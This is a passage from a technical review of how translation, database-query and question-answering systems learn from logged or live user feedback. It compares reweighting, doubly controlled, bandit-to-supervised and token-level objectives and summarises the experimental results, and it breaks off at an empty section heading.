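The 2017 experiments used statistical translation systems in which learning adjusted only 12 or 14 weights. A German-English system trained on general text translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks, and a French-English system trained on parliamentary proceedings translated 30,000 sentences of news commentary. For each sentence, the researchers logged the system's top translation and its sentence-level BLEU, which served as simulated feedback. They then trained on the log and measured BLEU on new sentences:

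| Training | TED talks | News commentary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| Doubly controlled, ĉ = 1 | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| Doubly controlled, calculated ĉ | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best objective achieved 72% of the gain from training on references for the talks and 40% for the news. The calculated ĉ averaged 1.35 on the talks, where it helped, but never exceeded 1.14 on the news. The 2016 live-learning experiment gained 1.26 BLEU points on news commentary from about 4.3 million scores, while offline training gained 1.13 points from 30,000 scores, one per sentence. The two set-ups differed in detail, but offline training clearly made better use of each score.

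The reward model was fairly crude. Its estimates were off by about 15 BLEU points for a typical TED translation and 11 for a typical news translation, although the errors nearly cancelled out over the whole log. It still improved learning on both tasks.

The researchers also made logs by sampling translations, so that IPS could work as intended. On the talks, the three methods gained 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09 points from these logs, compared with 0.67, 1.41 and 2.02 from the deterministic log. Exploration therefore added almost nothing to the best result. The researchers suggest that varied inputs take the place of exploration. A system that always shows its top translation will still translate the same phrase differently in different sentences, and the scores show which version suits which context. This is a conjecture, and the small number of weights probably helped too, since the score for one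 translation is then informative about how to translate everything else.

Logs were much less useful for testing a new system. The researchers sampled translations of 10,000 sentences from the old system and tried to predict the BLEU of the system tuned on references. On the talks, their estimates were between 4 and 8 points too high. On the news, the reweighted IPS estimate was 7.8 points too low, while the best method's estimate was about 1 point too high. The real difference between the two systems was less than 3 points. A company that wants to test an update before releasing it therefore needs some reference translations or a small live trial. The researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 reference translations to decide when to stop training.

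### Reweighting with minibatches

The reweighted objective compares each output with the rest of the log. In the 2017 experiments, each update used 10,000 or 30,000 sentences, which is feasible for a model with 14 weights. But developers train neural networks on minibatches of perhaps 30 to 80 examples, and reweighting within a minibatch compares each output only with the others in it. If the rewards in a minibatch are 0.1 and 0.2, the update makes the output with reward 0.2 more likely, although both outputs are bad.

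Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, proposed one-step-late reweighting. The numerator uses the current minibatch of m examples, while the denominator covers the whole log of n examples but uses the parameters w′ from an earlier point in training:

DPM+OSL = [ (1/m) Σ r_t p_w(y_t|x_t) ] / [ (1/n) Σ p_w′(y_t|x_t) ]

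The developer recalculates the denominator periodically. In a simulation with map queries, recalculating it four times per pass through the log raised F1 by 0.56 points compared with no reweighting, while calculating it only once had no effect. Recalculating after every minibatch would have added about 5.5 hours to each pass.

With this solution, the denominator no longer depends on the current parameters, so the gradient loses the term that pushed b down. The update becomes the plain DPM update divided by a number that changes occasionally. For outputs with positive rewards, this changes the size of the updates but not their direction, so a translation with a reward of 0.1 still becomes more likely. Losing this term matters less when users mark outputs simply as right or wrong, as they did with the map queries, because a wrong output has a reward of 0 and has no effect on training. In *Deep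 Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) found a way to train on minibatches that keeps the downward push. Jeunen and Gupta explain that optimising the reweighted objective is equivalent to optimising plain IPS with a particular baseline.

Kreutzer and colleagues tested these objectives on neural translation systems in simulations for their eBay study. They reweighted within minibatches and subtracted a running average from the rewards.

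| Training | News commentary | Product titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.55 | 28.38 |
| Reweighted, from a log | 27.54 | 30.19 |
| Doubly controlled, from a log | 28.20 | 31.11 |
| Learning live from scores | 28.02 | 31.78 |
| Reference translations | 32.48 | 31.72 |

The doubly controlled objective came close to live learning on product titles and slightly exceeded it on news. When the researchers shuffled the rewards for the product titles, BLEU fell to 28.20, so the system had learned from the scores and not just from seeing more titles. But the rewards were simulated, and the reward model could predict them well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores, compared with 0.12 when the researchers trained it on customers' star ratings.

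### Keeping only the well-rated outputs

The simplest way to use a log is bandit-to-supervised conversion. The developer trains only on the outputs with good feedback, treating them as correct answers. Iyer and colleagues did this with the database queries that users marked as right. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the developer would keep only the first translation and maximise log a, which is highest at a = 1. The method needs neither propensities nor a reward model, and it works with minibatches of any size.

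The conversion's updates resemble those of DPM. For an output with a reward of 1, the conversion follows ∇log p and DPM follows p ∇log p, so DPM's update is much smaller when the output is improbable. In a softmax over complete outputs, the gradient with respect to the logit of an output with a probability of 0.01 is 0.99 under the conversion and 0.0099 under DPM. Long outputs are nearly always improbable. For example, if a system gives each of twenty words a probability of 0.8, the sentence has a probability of about 0.01. For this reason, the eBay researchers adjusted the probabilities in DPM for length.

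Dropping the factor may not always be right. *On the Generalization of SFT* puts a similar factor back into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by multiplying the loss for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the token's probability. This improved results on several difficult tasks.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the conversion works as well as it does. When outputs are either right or wrong, training on the right ones maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, because any probability p is at least 1 + log p. The bound is tight when p is 0.9, where 1 + log p is 0.895, but useless when p is 0.01, where it is −3.6. They propose an importance-weighted version of supervised training with a tighter bound.

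The eBay researchers had expected the conversion to do poorly on a log without exploration, but found it "very hard to beat". On map queries, the conversion did better than DPM, with or without one-step-late reweighting, when the simulated log was large and each query had only one score. On eBay's ratings, however, a random selection of logged translations worked about as well as the five-star ones, so that comparison doesn't show that the filtering helped. A developer should therefore also try training on the unfiltered log.

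The conversion discards information. A translation with a reward of 0.6 counts the same as one with 1.0 if both pass the threshold, and the system learns nothing from outputs that fall below it. Le Roux and colleagues point out that on hard problems there may be few good outputs to keep. They also argue that a system trained only on the good outputs stays close to the one that produced them, which limits how much it can improve before the developer must collect a new log.

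If the developer gives bad outputs a reward of −1 and applies the REINFORCE update to a log, the objective contains −log p for each bad output, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. This term grows without limit as p approaches 0, so training keeps lowering p long after the output has become rare, which eventually damages the model. The problem does not arise when a system learns from its own fresh samples, because it soon stops producing the bad outputs.

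Le Roux and colleagues therefore give good outputs the full supervised update but weight the update for bad ones by p/q, capped at 1. In a deterministic log, q is 1, so the weight is p, as in DPM, and the update shrinks as the output becomes less likely. They tested the method by training Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. As the model moved away from the one that had generated the training data, plain REINFORCE made it substantially worse, while their method continued to improve it. A program checked the answers, so the rewards were more reliable than customers' ratings.

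## Users judging database queries

Someone who asks a database how many students have a grade average above 3.5 and gets the answer 103 can't easily check it, because counting the students by hand would take hours. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* to argue that developers can't expect users to confirm results. Most users can't read the SQL either, so the choice of what to ask them to judge matters a good deal. Researchers have asked users to judge the result itself, a description of the query in plain words, and single parts of the query.

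### Right and wrong results

*Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) tested how much a parser could learn from judgments of results if those judgments were always right. The researchers used Geoquery, a collection of 880 questions about US geography. For "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", a query received +1 if it returned New Mexico and −1 if it returned anything else. They argued that any user could give this kind of feedback, but in the experiment a program gave it by comparing each result with the known answer. A user who didn't know the answer might well have accepted a wrong one, such as Oklahoma.

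They compared two ways of learning from the judgments. One trained a classifier to separate accepted queries from rejected ones, and the parser then chose the query with the best classifier score. The other, an early form of bandit-to-supervised conversion, kept only the accepted queries and trained the parser to rank each above every alternative. In both cases, the parser answered the same 250 questions again after each round of training and received new judgments, which would have been tedious for a real user to give.

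On 250 new questions, the classifier method answered 69.2% correctly and the conversion 73.2%. Training on annotated queries reached 80.4%. The conversion did better than the classifier method even though it used none of the rejections. Rejections are less informative than acceptances because each one rules out a single query among a vast number, whereas an acceptance suggests that nearly all the others are wrong.

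### A live test with academic papers

Iyer and colleagues had real users ask questions about academic papers and judge the results. After each round, the researchers retrained the parser on all the queries accepted so far and on queries that a hired SQL writer wrote for the questions whose results users had rejected, along with automatic paraphrases of the questions.

They started with only artificial data. They filled 22 templates with the names of the database's tables and columns to make 640 pairs, then increased the number to 1,746 by paraphrasing.

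The interface had two aids for users who couldn't read the query. It highlighted the names it had recognised in the question and labelled each as an author, a venue or a year, so a user could see if it had mistaken a person for a keyword. It also displayed a differently worded question that led to the same query. If that question didn't mean the same as the user's, the query was probably wrong. This second aid only worked when the training data already contained the same query, apart from the names in it, so it was unavailable for new kinds of query, where users most need help.

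Users chose among five responses:

| Response | When it applies | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The user is satisfied | The parser's query becomes training data |
| Incomplete Result | The query is right but the database lacks some data | The parser's query becomes training data |
| Wrong Types | The system misidentified a name | The SQL writer answers it |
| Wrong Result | The result is clearly wrong | The SQL writer answers it |
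| Can't Tell | The user is unsure | The SQL writer answers it |

The experiment had three stages, with ten new users in each. All were graduate students in computer science, and each asked at least ten questions. Users accepted 25% of the results in the first stage, 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third.

These accuracy figures are based on users' verdicts, so they depend on how well users judged. Iyer and colleagues checked the feedback from the third stage and found that users had rejected 6.1% of the correct queries and accepted 6.3% of the incorrect ones. Most of the mistaken rejections concerned counts and other totals, where the database was incomplete and users chose "Wrong Result" instead of "Incomplete Result". If a is the true share of correct queries, then 0.939a + 0.063(1 − a) = 0.635, which gives a true accuracy of about 65%. This is close to the users' figure of 63.5% because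 the two kinds of error almost cancelled out.

The 6.3% figure may overstate how well users spotted errors. In the third stage, 22.3% of all queries failed to run, and rejecting those takes no skill. If the 6.3% includes them, users accepted more than one in six of the wrong queries that returned a result.

It is also unclear how much the accepted queries contributed to the improvement. In the first stage users rejected three quarters of the results, so most of the new training data came from the SQL writer. The parser could already produce the queries that users accepted. The experiment did not test a parser trained without them, and the feedback may have been useful mainly for showing where paid annotation was necessary. With only around a hundred questions per stage, the rise from 53.7% to 63.5% could also be due to chance, though the rise from 25% could not. When the researchers later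 trained the parser on 600 annotated questions about papers and tested it on 216 others, it answered 67% correctly.

In a simulation with perfect feedback, retraining the parser more often reduced the annotation needed. The researchers fed the parser Geoquery's 600 training questions in batches and retrained it after each batch. With batches of 150, 70.2% of the questions needed an annotated query because the parser's first attempt was wrong. The share fell to 60.4% with batches of 100 and 54.3% with batches of 50, which is about 95 fewer annotations than with batches of 150. With batches of 50, only a twelfth of the questions go to a parser that has learned only from templates, compared with a quarter with batches of 150.

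### Describing the query in words

Lawrence and Riezler worked with OpenStreetMap, a geographical database that volunteers maintain. It lists 951 hotels in Paris, a number that no user could confirm, so they asked people to judge the query instead of the result. A program turned each query into a short form with statements of up to eight types, such as the town, the kind of place or the direction. The user marked each statement "Yes" or "No" according to whether the question contained that information.

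For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the parser produced a query that searched to the south. A careful user would fill in the form like this:

| Statement | In the question? |
|---|---|
| Town: Heidelberg | Yes |
| Points of interest: place, town | Yes |
| Question type: how many | Yes |
| Proximity: around/near | Yes |
| Cardinal direction: south | No |
| Distance: around town distance | Yes? |

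Users can do this without knowing the query language or the towns around Heidelberg. They could hover over an unfamiliar map label to read its definition. The last row is awkward because the search distance was a default that wasn't in the question, so a literal-minded user could reasonably mark it "No".

Nine recruited people judged 995 queries. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, or about four and a half hours in total, and finished 728 forms in under ten seconds. They approved every statement on the form for 531 queries. But they had not asked the questions themselves, and a program had generated most of the questions from lists of map labels. The experiment therefore tested whether people can compare a query with a written question, which is easier than deciding whether an answer serves their own purpose.

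The program then traced each statement back to the query tokens that had produced it. Tokens that had produced a rejected statement received a reward of 0, and all others received 1. The researchers compared these token-level rewards with a single reward for the whole query, which was 1 only if the user had approved every statement. They also ran a larger experiment with simulated feedback on 22,765 queries, in which a token received a reward of 1 if the annotated query had the same token in the same position.

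All versions started from a parser trained on 2,000 annotated pairs. The scores are answer F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of returned answers that were correct.

| Training | 995 human judgments | 22,765 simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Fully correct queries only (conversion) | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Whole-query rewards (DPM) | 58.04 | 61.80 |
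| Whole-query rewards, one-step-late reweighting | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late reweighting | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained about one point from human feedback and seven points from 23 times as many simulated judgments. The gain from human feedback is statistically significant but small. No simulated run used only 995 judgments, the size of the human log, so the effects of human error and log size can't be separated.

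People may have been lenient. They fully approved 53% of the queries they saw, while 46% of the queries in the larger log matched the annotated ones. Some of this gap must come from queries that are written differently from the annotated ones but mean the same thing.

### Why partial credit helped

With a reward for the whole query, the parser learns nothing from the 464 queries in which users rejected at least one statement. The Heidelberg query is a typical example, with only the direction wrong. With token-level rewards, training raises the probability of the tokens for "Heidelberg", "town" and "how many", and leaves the token for "south" alone.

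The token-level objective sums the log-probabilities of all approved tokens. For a fully correct query, its update is the same as the conversion's, apart from scaling, but it also uses the correct parts of incorrect queries. The difference between their scores therefore shows the benefit of partial credit. This difference was 0.63 points with simulated feedback and 0.32 with human feedback, and only the simulated difference was significant. The larger gap of 2.05 points between token-level and whole-query rewards in the simulation also reflects DPM's small updates for long outputs.

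A reward of 0 doesn't make "south" less likely or show that "north" is correct. The parser can only learn the right token from other queries in which it got that token right. Lawrence and Riezler examined the questions that the parser answered correctly only after training on human feedback. In 90% of them, training had corrected a map label. For a florist in Manchester, for example, the original parser had searched for places labelled as retail land, and the new one searched for florists' shops. Training had corrected the type of question in another 6% and the structure of the query in 4%. The large share of label corrections fits the way the parser learns, because labels recur in many questions and the parser has more chances to get them right.

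### Asking about uncertain parts

Yao and colleagues' parser asks for feedback while it is still building the query. At each step, such as choosing a column or a comparison sign, it continues if its top-ranked option has a probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise it asks the user a multiple-choice question in ordinary language.

In their example, a user asks about the school or club team of the basketball player Jalen Rose. The parser is about to look for his name in the team column, but the probability of that step is below the threshold, so it asks the user. The user picks the player column, and the parser completes the rest of the query. To answer, the user only needs to know that Jalen Rose is a player.

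After every 1,000 questions, the developer retrains the parser on all the steps collected so far. Steps that the user confirmed or chose count as correct. If the user answers "none of the above", the step is ignored in training. Steps that the parser took without asking also count as correct, so any confident mistakes become training data. The researchers prove a limit on how far this method can fall behind training on annotated queries. The limit depends on how often the parser is both confident and wrong, and it grows with the square of the number of steps, so long queries are riskier. The proof assumes a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have.

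They tested the method on WikiSQL, a large set of questions answerable with simple queries on one table. With this method, a parser that started from 5,636 annotated pairs, a tenth of the training data, reached 77.6% exact matches with the annotated queries. Annotating all the remaining questions instead gave 79.4%. The interactive method needed less than a tenth as many annotations, counting each user answer and each step of an annotated query as one. It asked users at most one question per query on average. A parser that started from only 564 pairs did much worse, presumably because it made more mistakes with high confidence.

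The researchers also simulated users who judged only the results and never made an error. The parser learned less from them than from the multiple-choice questions, mainly because some wrong queries returned the right result and entered the training data, which better judges would not prevent. Exact-match evaluation slightly exaggerates this problem because it also counts equivalent queries as wrong.

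On the more complex queries of Spider, the interactive method fell much further behind full annotation. The parser was so overconfident that the researchers raised the threshold to 0.995, and they found that more training data did not fix the problem. The method's main weakness is deciding when to ask, since a hypothetical parser that always recognised its own mistakes matched full annotation on WikiSQL with 6% of the annotations.

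All these users were simulated, and they always picked the right option if the parser offered it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) summarises two user studies in which real people did not. In one, 30 participants completed 56% of tasks correctly with MISP, the question-asking system on which Yao and colleagues built theirs. They completed 85% with SQLucid, an interface that explains the query in words, highlights which parts of the question correspond to which parts of the SQL, and allows direct editing. In the other study, dialogue like MISP's often introduced new errors and frustrated users, and none of the aids tested was significantly better than editing the SQL by hand. Both studies measured whether people got the right answer, not whether a parser learned from them, but a parser trained on their choices would also have been trained on their mistakes.

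### Systems built on language models

Knowing SQL doesn't make someone a reliable judge either. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave twelve database tasks to twenty people who could write SQL. Ten used a commercial interface in which GPT-4o wrote queries for them to check and edit, and ten wrote their own. Those with generated queries took 31% less time per task but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the system kept timing out.

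Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. Among the eleven participants whose spoken remarks during the task could be analysed, positive remarks did not reliably predict a correct answer, so a thumbs-up from these users would have been weak evidence that an answer was correct.

Several recent systems learn from users without retraining a model. They store approved queries or corrections and add them to the language model's prompt for similar questions. *FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for searching cancer trials in which clinicians accept, edit or reject each query. Accepted and edited queries join a bank of examples, which began with 500 questions by an oncology researcher. The system then makes small changes to approved queries and has a language model write a matching question for each variant.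 It keeps a variant if it returns any rows at all, which is a weak test of whether the new question and query match. With this design, the language model Qwen3 returned exactly the right result for 40.9% of test questions, compared with 26.9% when given only the question. But this test did not measure whether accuracy rose as clinicians gave feedback.

The same gap appears in reports from companies. OpenAI's internal data agent offers to save employees' corrections, either for one person or for everyone. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, give the example of a filter for one experiment, which works only with an exact text string that the agent could not have guessed. They check the agent against hand-written queries, which guards against bad updates, but they do not report its accuracy before and after users' corrections. *GenEdit* (2025) describes a more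 cautious system that turns a user's complaint into proposed edits to its stored examples and instructions, and the user then reviews and tests them.

LinkedIn's query-writing chatbot has more than 300 users a week, according to *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025). In a survey, 39% of users rated its queries as correct or in need of only minor changes, and 95% rated them a pass or better, though a pass still allowed for "some modifications". A third of sessions end with the user pasting code from the chatbot into the SQL editor. Given the survey, many of those queries probably needed repairs, so a developer who treated every paste as approval would train on faulty SQL.

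Users can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If two products tie for the highest sales, one user who asks for the "top product" may want a single row and another may want both. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) describes a store of written hints designed to keep competing interpretations, some tied to particular users. The hints raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 62.0% to 79.4% on the 113 questions used to create them, with smaller gains on other questions. Chen, Song and Li derived these hints from database error messages and known answers, and left learning from users for future work.

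*Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy before and after feedback from a simulated user. A second copy of GPT-4o saw the correct query and explained each mistake until the agent got it right, for up to 25 steps. The agent then stored the final query and the lessons from the conversation. Its accuracy on the same questions, when it answered them again without help, rose from 32.9% to 81.7%. A version that stored only the questions and their final queries reached 76.9%, so most of the benefit on repeated questions came from remembering queries already known to be correct. In a simpler agent that wrote each query in a single step, adding the lessons lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 64.5%.

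## Users judging extracted answers

Users can check an extracted answer in seconds if the system highlights it in the passage. For example, someone who asks when the Tay Bridge collapsed and gets the answer "28 December 1879" can see from the surrounding sentence that this is the date of the collapse, not the opening. Unlike most people who query a database, this user can see the evidence and only needs to be able to read it. The user checks only whether the passage supports the answer. Gao and colleagues, who simulated this kind of feedback in 2022, do not consider passages that are wrong or deliberately misleading.

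The system also has far fewer outputs to choose from than a translation system does. But a passage of 800 tokens, the maximum in their experiments, still contains 320,400 possible spans. An untrained system would almost never pick the right one, so users would reject nearly all its answers. The researchers therefore started with systems trained on a few annotated examples.

### From a verdict to an update

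In the online version, the system highlights its most probable span and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct or −0.1 if it is wrong. It then makes a REINFORCE update before the next question.

Suppose the system gives "June 1878" a probability of 0.5, "28 December 1879" 0.3 and "December 1879" 0.2. It shows "June 1878" and the user rejects it. If the three spans are the options in a single softmax, their logits change by −0.05, +0.03 and +0.02, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the system had instead given the correct date a probability of 0.5 and shown it, the user's approval would have raised that date's logit by 0.5, ten times the size of the drop caused by the rejection. The difference makes sense because approvals are more informative than rejections here too.

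In the offline version, the system answers every question with fixed parameters and logs each span with its reward and the probability q that the system gave it. The developer then trains on the whole log three times. Each update is multiplied by p/q, where p is the span's current probability, and this ratio is capped at 1. If a rejected span's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the effective reward shrinks from −0.1 to −0.02. If an accepted span's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio would be 1.8 but is capped at 1, so the reward stays at 1.

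The ratio stops training from pushing down rejected spans without limit, as does the weight that Le Roux and colleagues put on bad outputs. Gao and colleagues present the ratio as inverse propensity scoring, but it can't work as that when the system always shows its top span.

### Simulations on six datasets

A program simulated the user by comparing each span with the annotated one. It accepted a span only if its position matched exactly, so "December 1879" would have scored −0.1. The questions came from six datasets. Crowd workers wrote the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions about Wikipedia passages and the NewsQA questions about news articles. Natural Questions takes its questions from search logs. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with snippets of web pages, and SearchQA does the same with *Jeopardy!* questions.

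The system was SpanBERT, a small pretrained language model, and it passed once through each training set, which meant between about 62,000 and 117,000 verdicts. The scores are token F1 on other questions:

| Dataset | 64 annotated examples | After feedback | 1,024 annotated examples | After feedback | Full annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 80.0 |
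| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 83.8 |

Annotating another 960 questions would have achieved most of the rise from 18.0 to 81.6 on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, roughly 104,000 verdicts brought the weakest system to the same score as 1,024 annotated examples did. Learning from verdicts is worthwhile when they cost the developer nothing, as may be the case with verdicts from users, but a service with few users and a budget for a week of annotation would do better to annotate examples.

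Gao and colleagues suggest that faulty rewards caused the collapses on NewsQA and SearchQA and the failure to learn on TriviaQA. In SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program matched the answers to the web text, so some of the marked spans are probably wrong. Where they are, the simulated user would have rejected good answers. In NewsQA, human readers reached only 69.4 F1, which suggests unclear questions or unreliable annotation.

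This can't be the whole explanation. With 256 annotated examples and the same faulty rewards, NewsQA rose from 42.7 to 53.1 and SearchQA from 57.1 to 68.4. A lack of early positive feedback doesn't explain the failures either. Before learning from any feedback, the weakest SearchQA system gave the exact annotated span for 30% of the training questions, compared with 5% for the SQuAD system that later reached 81.6. Yet over its whole run, the SearchQA system received positive feedback on only 1% of its answers. When a system gets nearly everything wrong, rejections rule out particular spans but don't identify a good one, and without sampling the system has no other way to find one.

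With so few starting examples, the results also depend on which examples are used. The researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with five different sets of 64 examples. Four systems ended between 66.8 and 69.7, but the weakest fell from 6.7 to 1.4. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the five runs collapsed. With 1,024 examples, the final scores were stable on both datasets, but TriviaQA's 28-point gain in the table looks unusual compared with the repeats. Systems trained on four other sets of examples started between 55 and 63 and gained between 2 and 7 points.

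The researchers also flipped some of the verdicts at random. Where learning had worked with perfect feedback, flipping 8% made little difference to the final score. Flipping 20% could make a weak system fail, as happened on SQuAD with 64 examples, because wrong answers can then receive more approvals than correct ones. For every 100 answers, a system that is right 5% of the time would get approval for 4 correct answers and 19 wrong ones. A system that is right half the time, as the SQuAD system with 1,024 examples was, would get approval for 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Real users' errors are likely to be more systematic than random flips.

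Giving credit for partial overlap by using the F1 score as the reward didn't help, probably because about 85% of answers scored either 0 or 1 anyway. Sampling spans to explore alternatives, instead of always showing the top span, lowered the score from 80.0 to 73.6 on SQuAD and from 65.7 to 56.8 on HotpotQA when learning started from 256 examples.

### Learning live or from a log

Offline learning produced better final systems than online learning when the starting system was decent and the rewards were reliable. From 1,024 examples, it reached 73.2 on HotpotQA and 71.8 on Natural Questions, which were 2.7 and 3.9 points higher. The researchers attribute this to the ordinary training practice of making several passes over the data and lowering the learning rate on a schedule. But offline learning was more fragile. On SearchQA, also with 1,024 examples, it ended at 4.1, while online learning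 reached 70.3.

The final score doesn't reflect the quality of the answers users receive during training. In the SQuAD run that started from 64 examples, users approved 43% of the online system's answers over the whole period, because later users benefited from earlier verdicts. Users of the offline system would have received answers from the initial model throughout and approved 5%. Few people would keep using such a service long enough to supply 86,000 verdicts.

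### Starting from another kind of text

A developer with no annotated examples for a new subject may have plenty for an old one. Gao and colleagues trained a system on the full training set of each dataset and then let it learn from feedback on each of the others. F1 rose by more than 2 points in 22 of the 30 combinations. A system trained on SearchQA improved from 45 to 84 F1 on SQuAD. One trained on TriviaQA improved from 0.2 to 73 on HotpotQA, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the run from different starting parameters.

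Starting with a system trained on another dataset often worked better than starting with a small amount of in-domain annotation. After feedback, a system trained on SQuAD reached 75.9 on HotpotQA and 71.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 70.5 and 67.9 when starting with 1,024 in-domain examples. On SearchQA, however, the SQuAD system fell from 23.5 to 4.2. Of the systems trained on other datasets, only the one trained on TriviaQA improved on SearchQA, perhaps because both datasets use web snippets.

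Transfer mostly worked better with online learning, where users judge a system that has already partly adapted. In the worst case, a TriviaQA system that learned offline on NewsQA ended at 0.1, 57.5 points below its online counterpart. So a developer who deploys a system on unfamiliar material has reason to update it more than once, even if each update uses logged feedback.

### Many verdicts on the same question

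All these systems received one verdict per question. Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, explored what a system could learn from many. Their system answers a series of connected questions about a text. It draws several answers to each question, 97% of the time from its own distribution and 3% uniformly at random, and a simulated user marks each one as correct or incorrect. Each answer then gets a weight:

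w(y) = exp(±β) / s(y)

Here s(y) is the probability of drawing the answer, and the sign is plus for a correct answer and minus for an incorrect one. The method scales the weights to sum to 1 and trains on each answer in proportion to its weight.

The researchers set β to 76, so a correct answer gets about e¹⁵² times the weight of an equally probable incorrect one. If any of the drawn answers is correct, it gets practically all the weight, and the method amounts to bandit-to-supervised conversion. If all are wrong, the weights still add up to 1, and the less probable answers get more weight. For example, if the system draws two wrong answers once each, "June 1878" with probability 0.5 and "December 1879" with probability 0.2, their weights are 0.29 and 0.71. If the correct answer, "28 December 1879", has the remaining probability of 0.3, the logits change by −0.21 for "June 1878", +0.51 for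 "December 1879" and −0.30 for the correct answer, before multiplying by the learning rate. The update lowers the probability of the system's top answer, but it also lowers the probability of the correct answer, because the system did not draw it.

Campos and colleagues trained a system on a tenth of QuAC, a set of conversations about people in Wikipedia, and simulated feedback on the rest. They also took the QuAC system to DoQA, which has conversations based on online forums about cooking, films and travel. Their F1 scores show how close feedback came to training on the true answers:

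| Questions | Before | After feedback | After training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 49.03 | 53.07 | 55.10 |
| DoQA, cooking | 39.79 | 49.66 | 50.63 |
| DoQA, films | 40.89 | 47.28 | 46.79 |
| DoQA, travel | 35.64 | 47.19 | 47.12 |

The system needed verdicts on 50 answers per question in each pass. It made three passes on QuAC, so each question needed 150 verdicts, all of them accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a real service would need different users to ask the same question. That could work for the most popular questions on a help page, but for rare ones it would be no harder for the developer to write the answer.

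### Real questions, some without answers

The simulations guaranteed that every passage contained an answer, but people who don't know the answer to their question can't guarantee that. *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the program with people, and the possibility that a passage had no answer mattered more than anything else.

Paid crowd workers acted as people looking for information. Each worker picked a topic and an aspect of it, such as "Saladin" and "Death", and asked a question without knowing the answer or seeing the passage. The system then highlighted an answer in the passage, which was the matching section of Wikipedia, or indicated that there was none. The worker marked the response as correct, partially correct or wrong. One worker accepted "a fever" as the cause of Saladin's death. Another asked where St Albans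 got its name and rated "Alban" partially correct. That answer omitted that Alban was the first British saint, which was in the passage.

After about 200 interactions the researchers retrained the system, using equal numbers of new and old interactions in each batch, and deployed it again.

A verdict of "wrong" is ambiguous in this setting, since the system may have picked the wrong span or may have answered a question that the passage can't answer. The researchers therefore split the prediction in two. A classifier first decides whether the question is answerable, and only then does the system choose a span. Each decision gets its own reward:

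| Verdict | "Answerable" | The span shown | "Unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

If a user marks a span as wrong, the classifier gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing, because the feedback doesn't show whether "answerable" was the mistake. If a user marks "unanswerable" as wrong, the passage must contain an answer, and the classifier gets a reward of −1. One worker did this when the system predicted "unanswerable" for a question about the percentage of white residents, although the passage, which was about Reno, gave it as 74.2%. The penalty is large because the system had predicted "unanswerable" too often in pilot studies. Both decisions use the capped ratio from the offline algorithm, and an extra term in the objective regularises the classifier.

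The initial system was trained on 512 annotated examples. Over nine rounds and 1,831 interactions, the share of responses that workers marked correct rose from 47.7% to 69.4%, and the share marked wrong fell from 40.8% to 16.1%. To measure accuracy independently, the researchers randomly selected some workers who had just typed a question, asked them to answer it themselves, and collected two more annotations per question. On the resulting test set of 869 questions, F1 rose from 39.22 to 66.56.

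Most of the gain came from learning when not to answer. F1 rose from 55.43 to 62 on questions that the passage could answer, and from 12.5 to 74.09 on unanswerable ones, with most of the latter improvement after the first round. About 38% of the test questions were unanswerable, so they account for about 23 of the 27 points of overall gain. The starting system marked only 5.5% of questions as unanswerable, but by the third round the figure had settled near the true share. Deciding whether a question is answerable is probably much easier to learn from a few hundred user judgments than finding the answer, because it is a single yes-or-no decision that applies to every question.

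To test whether workers had learned to ask easier questions, the researchers brought back the starting system in the ninth round and randomly assigned workers to the old or new version without telling them which. The old system's approval rate was 47.9%, practically the same as in the first round, so the workers' questions had not become easier for it. The system also improved despite a good deal of careless judging. The researchers removed only workers who were sabotaging the task, such as those who always asked the same question, and 18% of the verdicts in a sample of 100 first-round interactions were faulty.

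### Different starts and schedules

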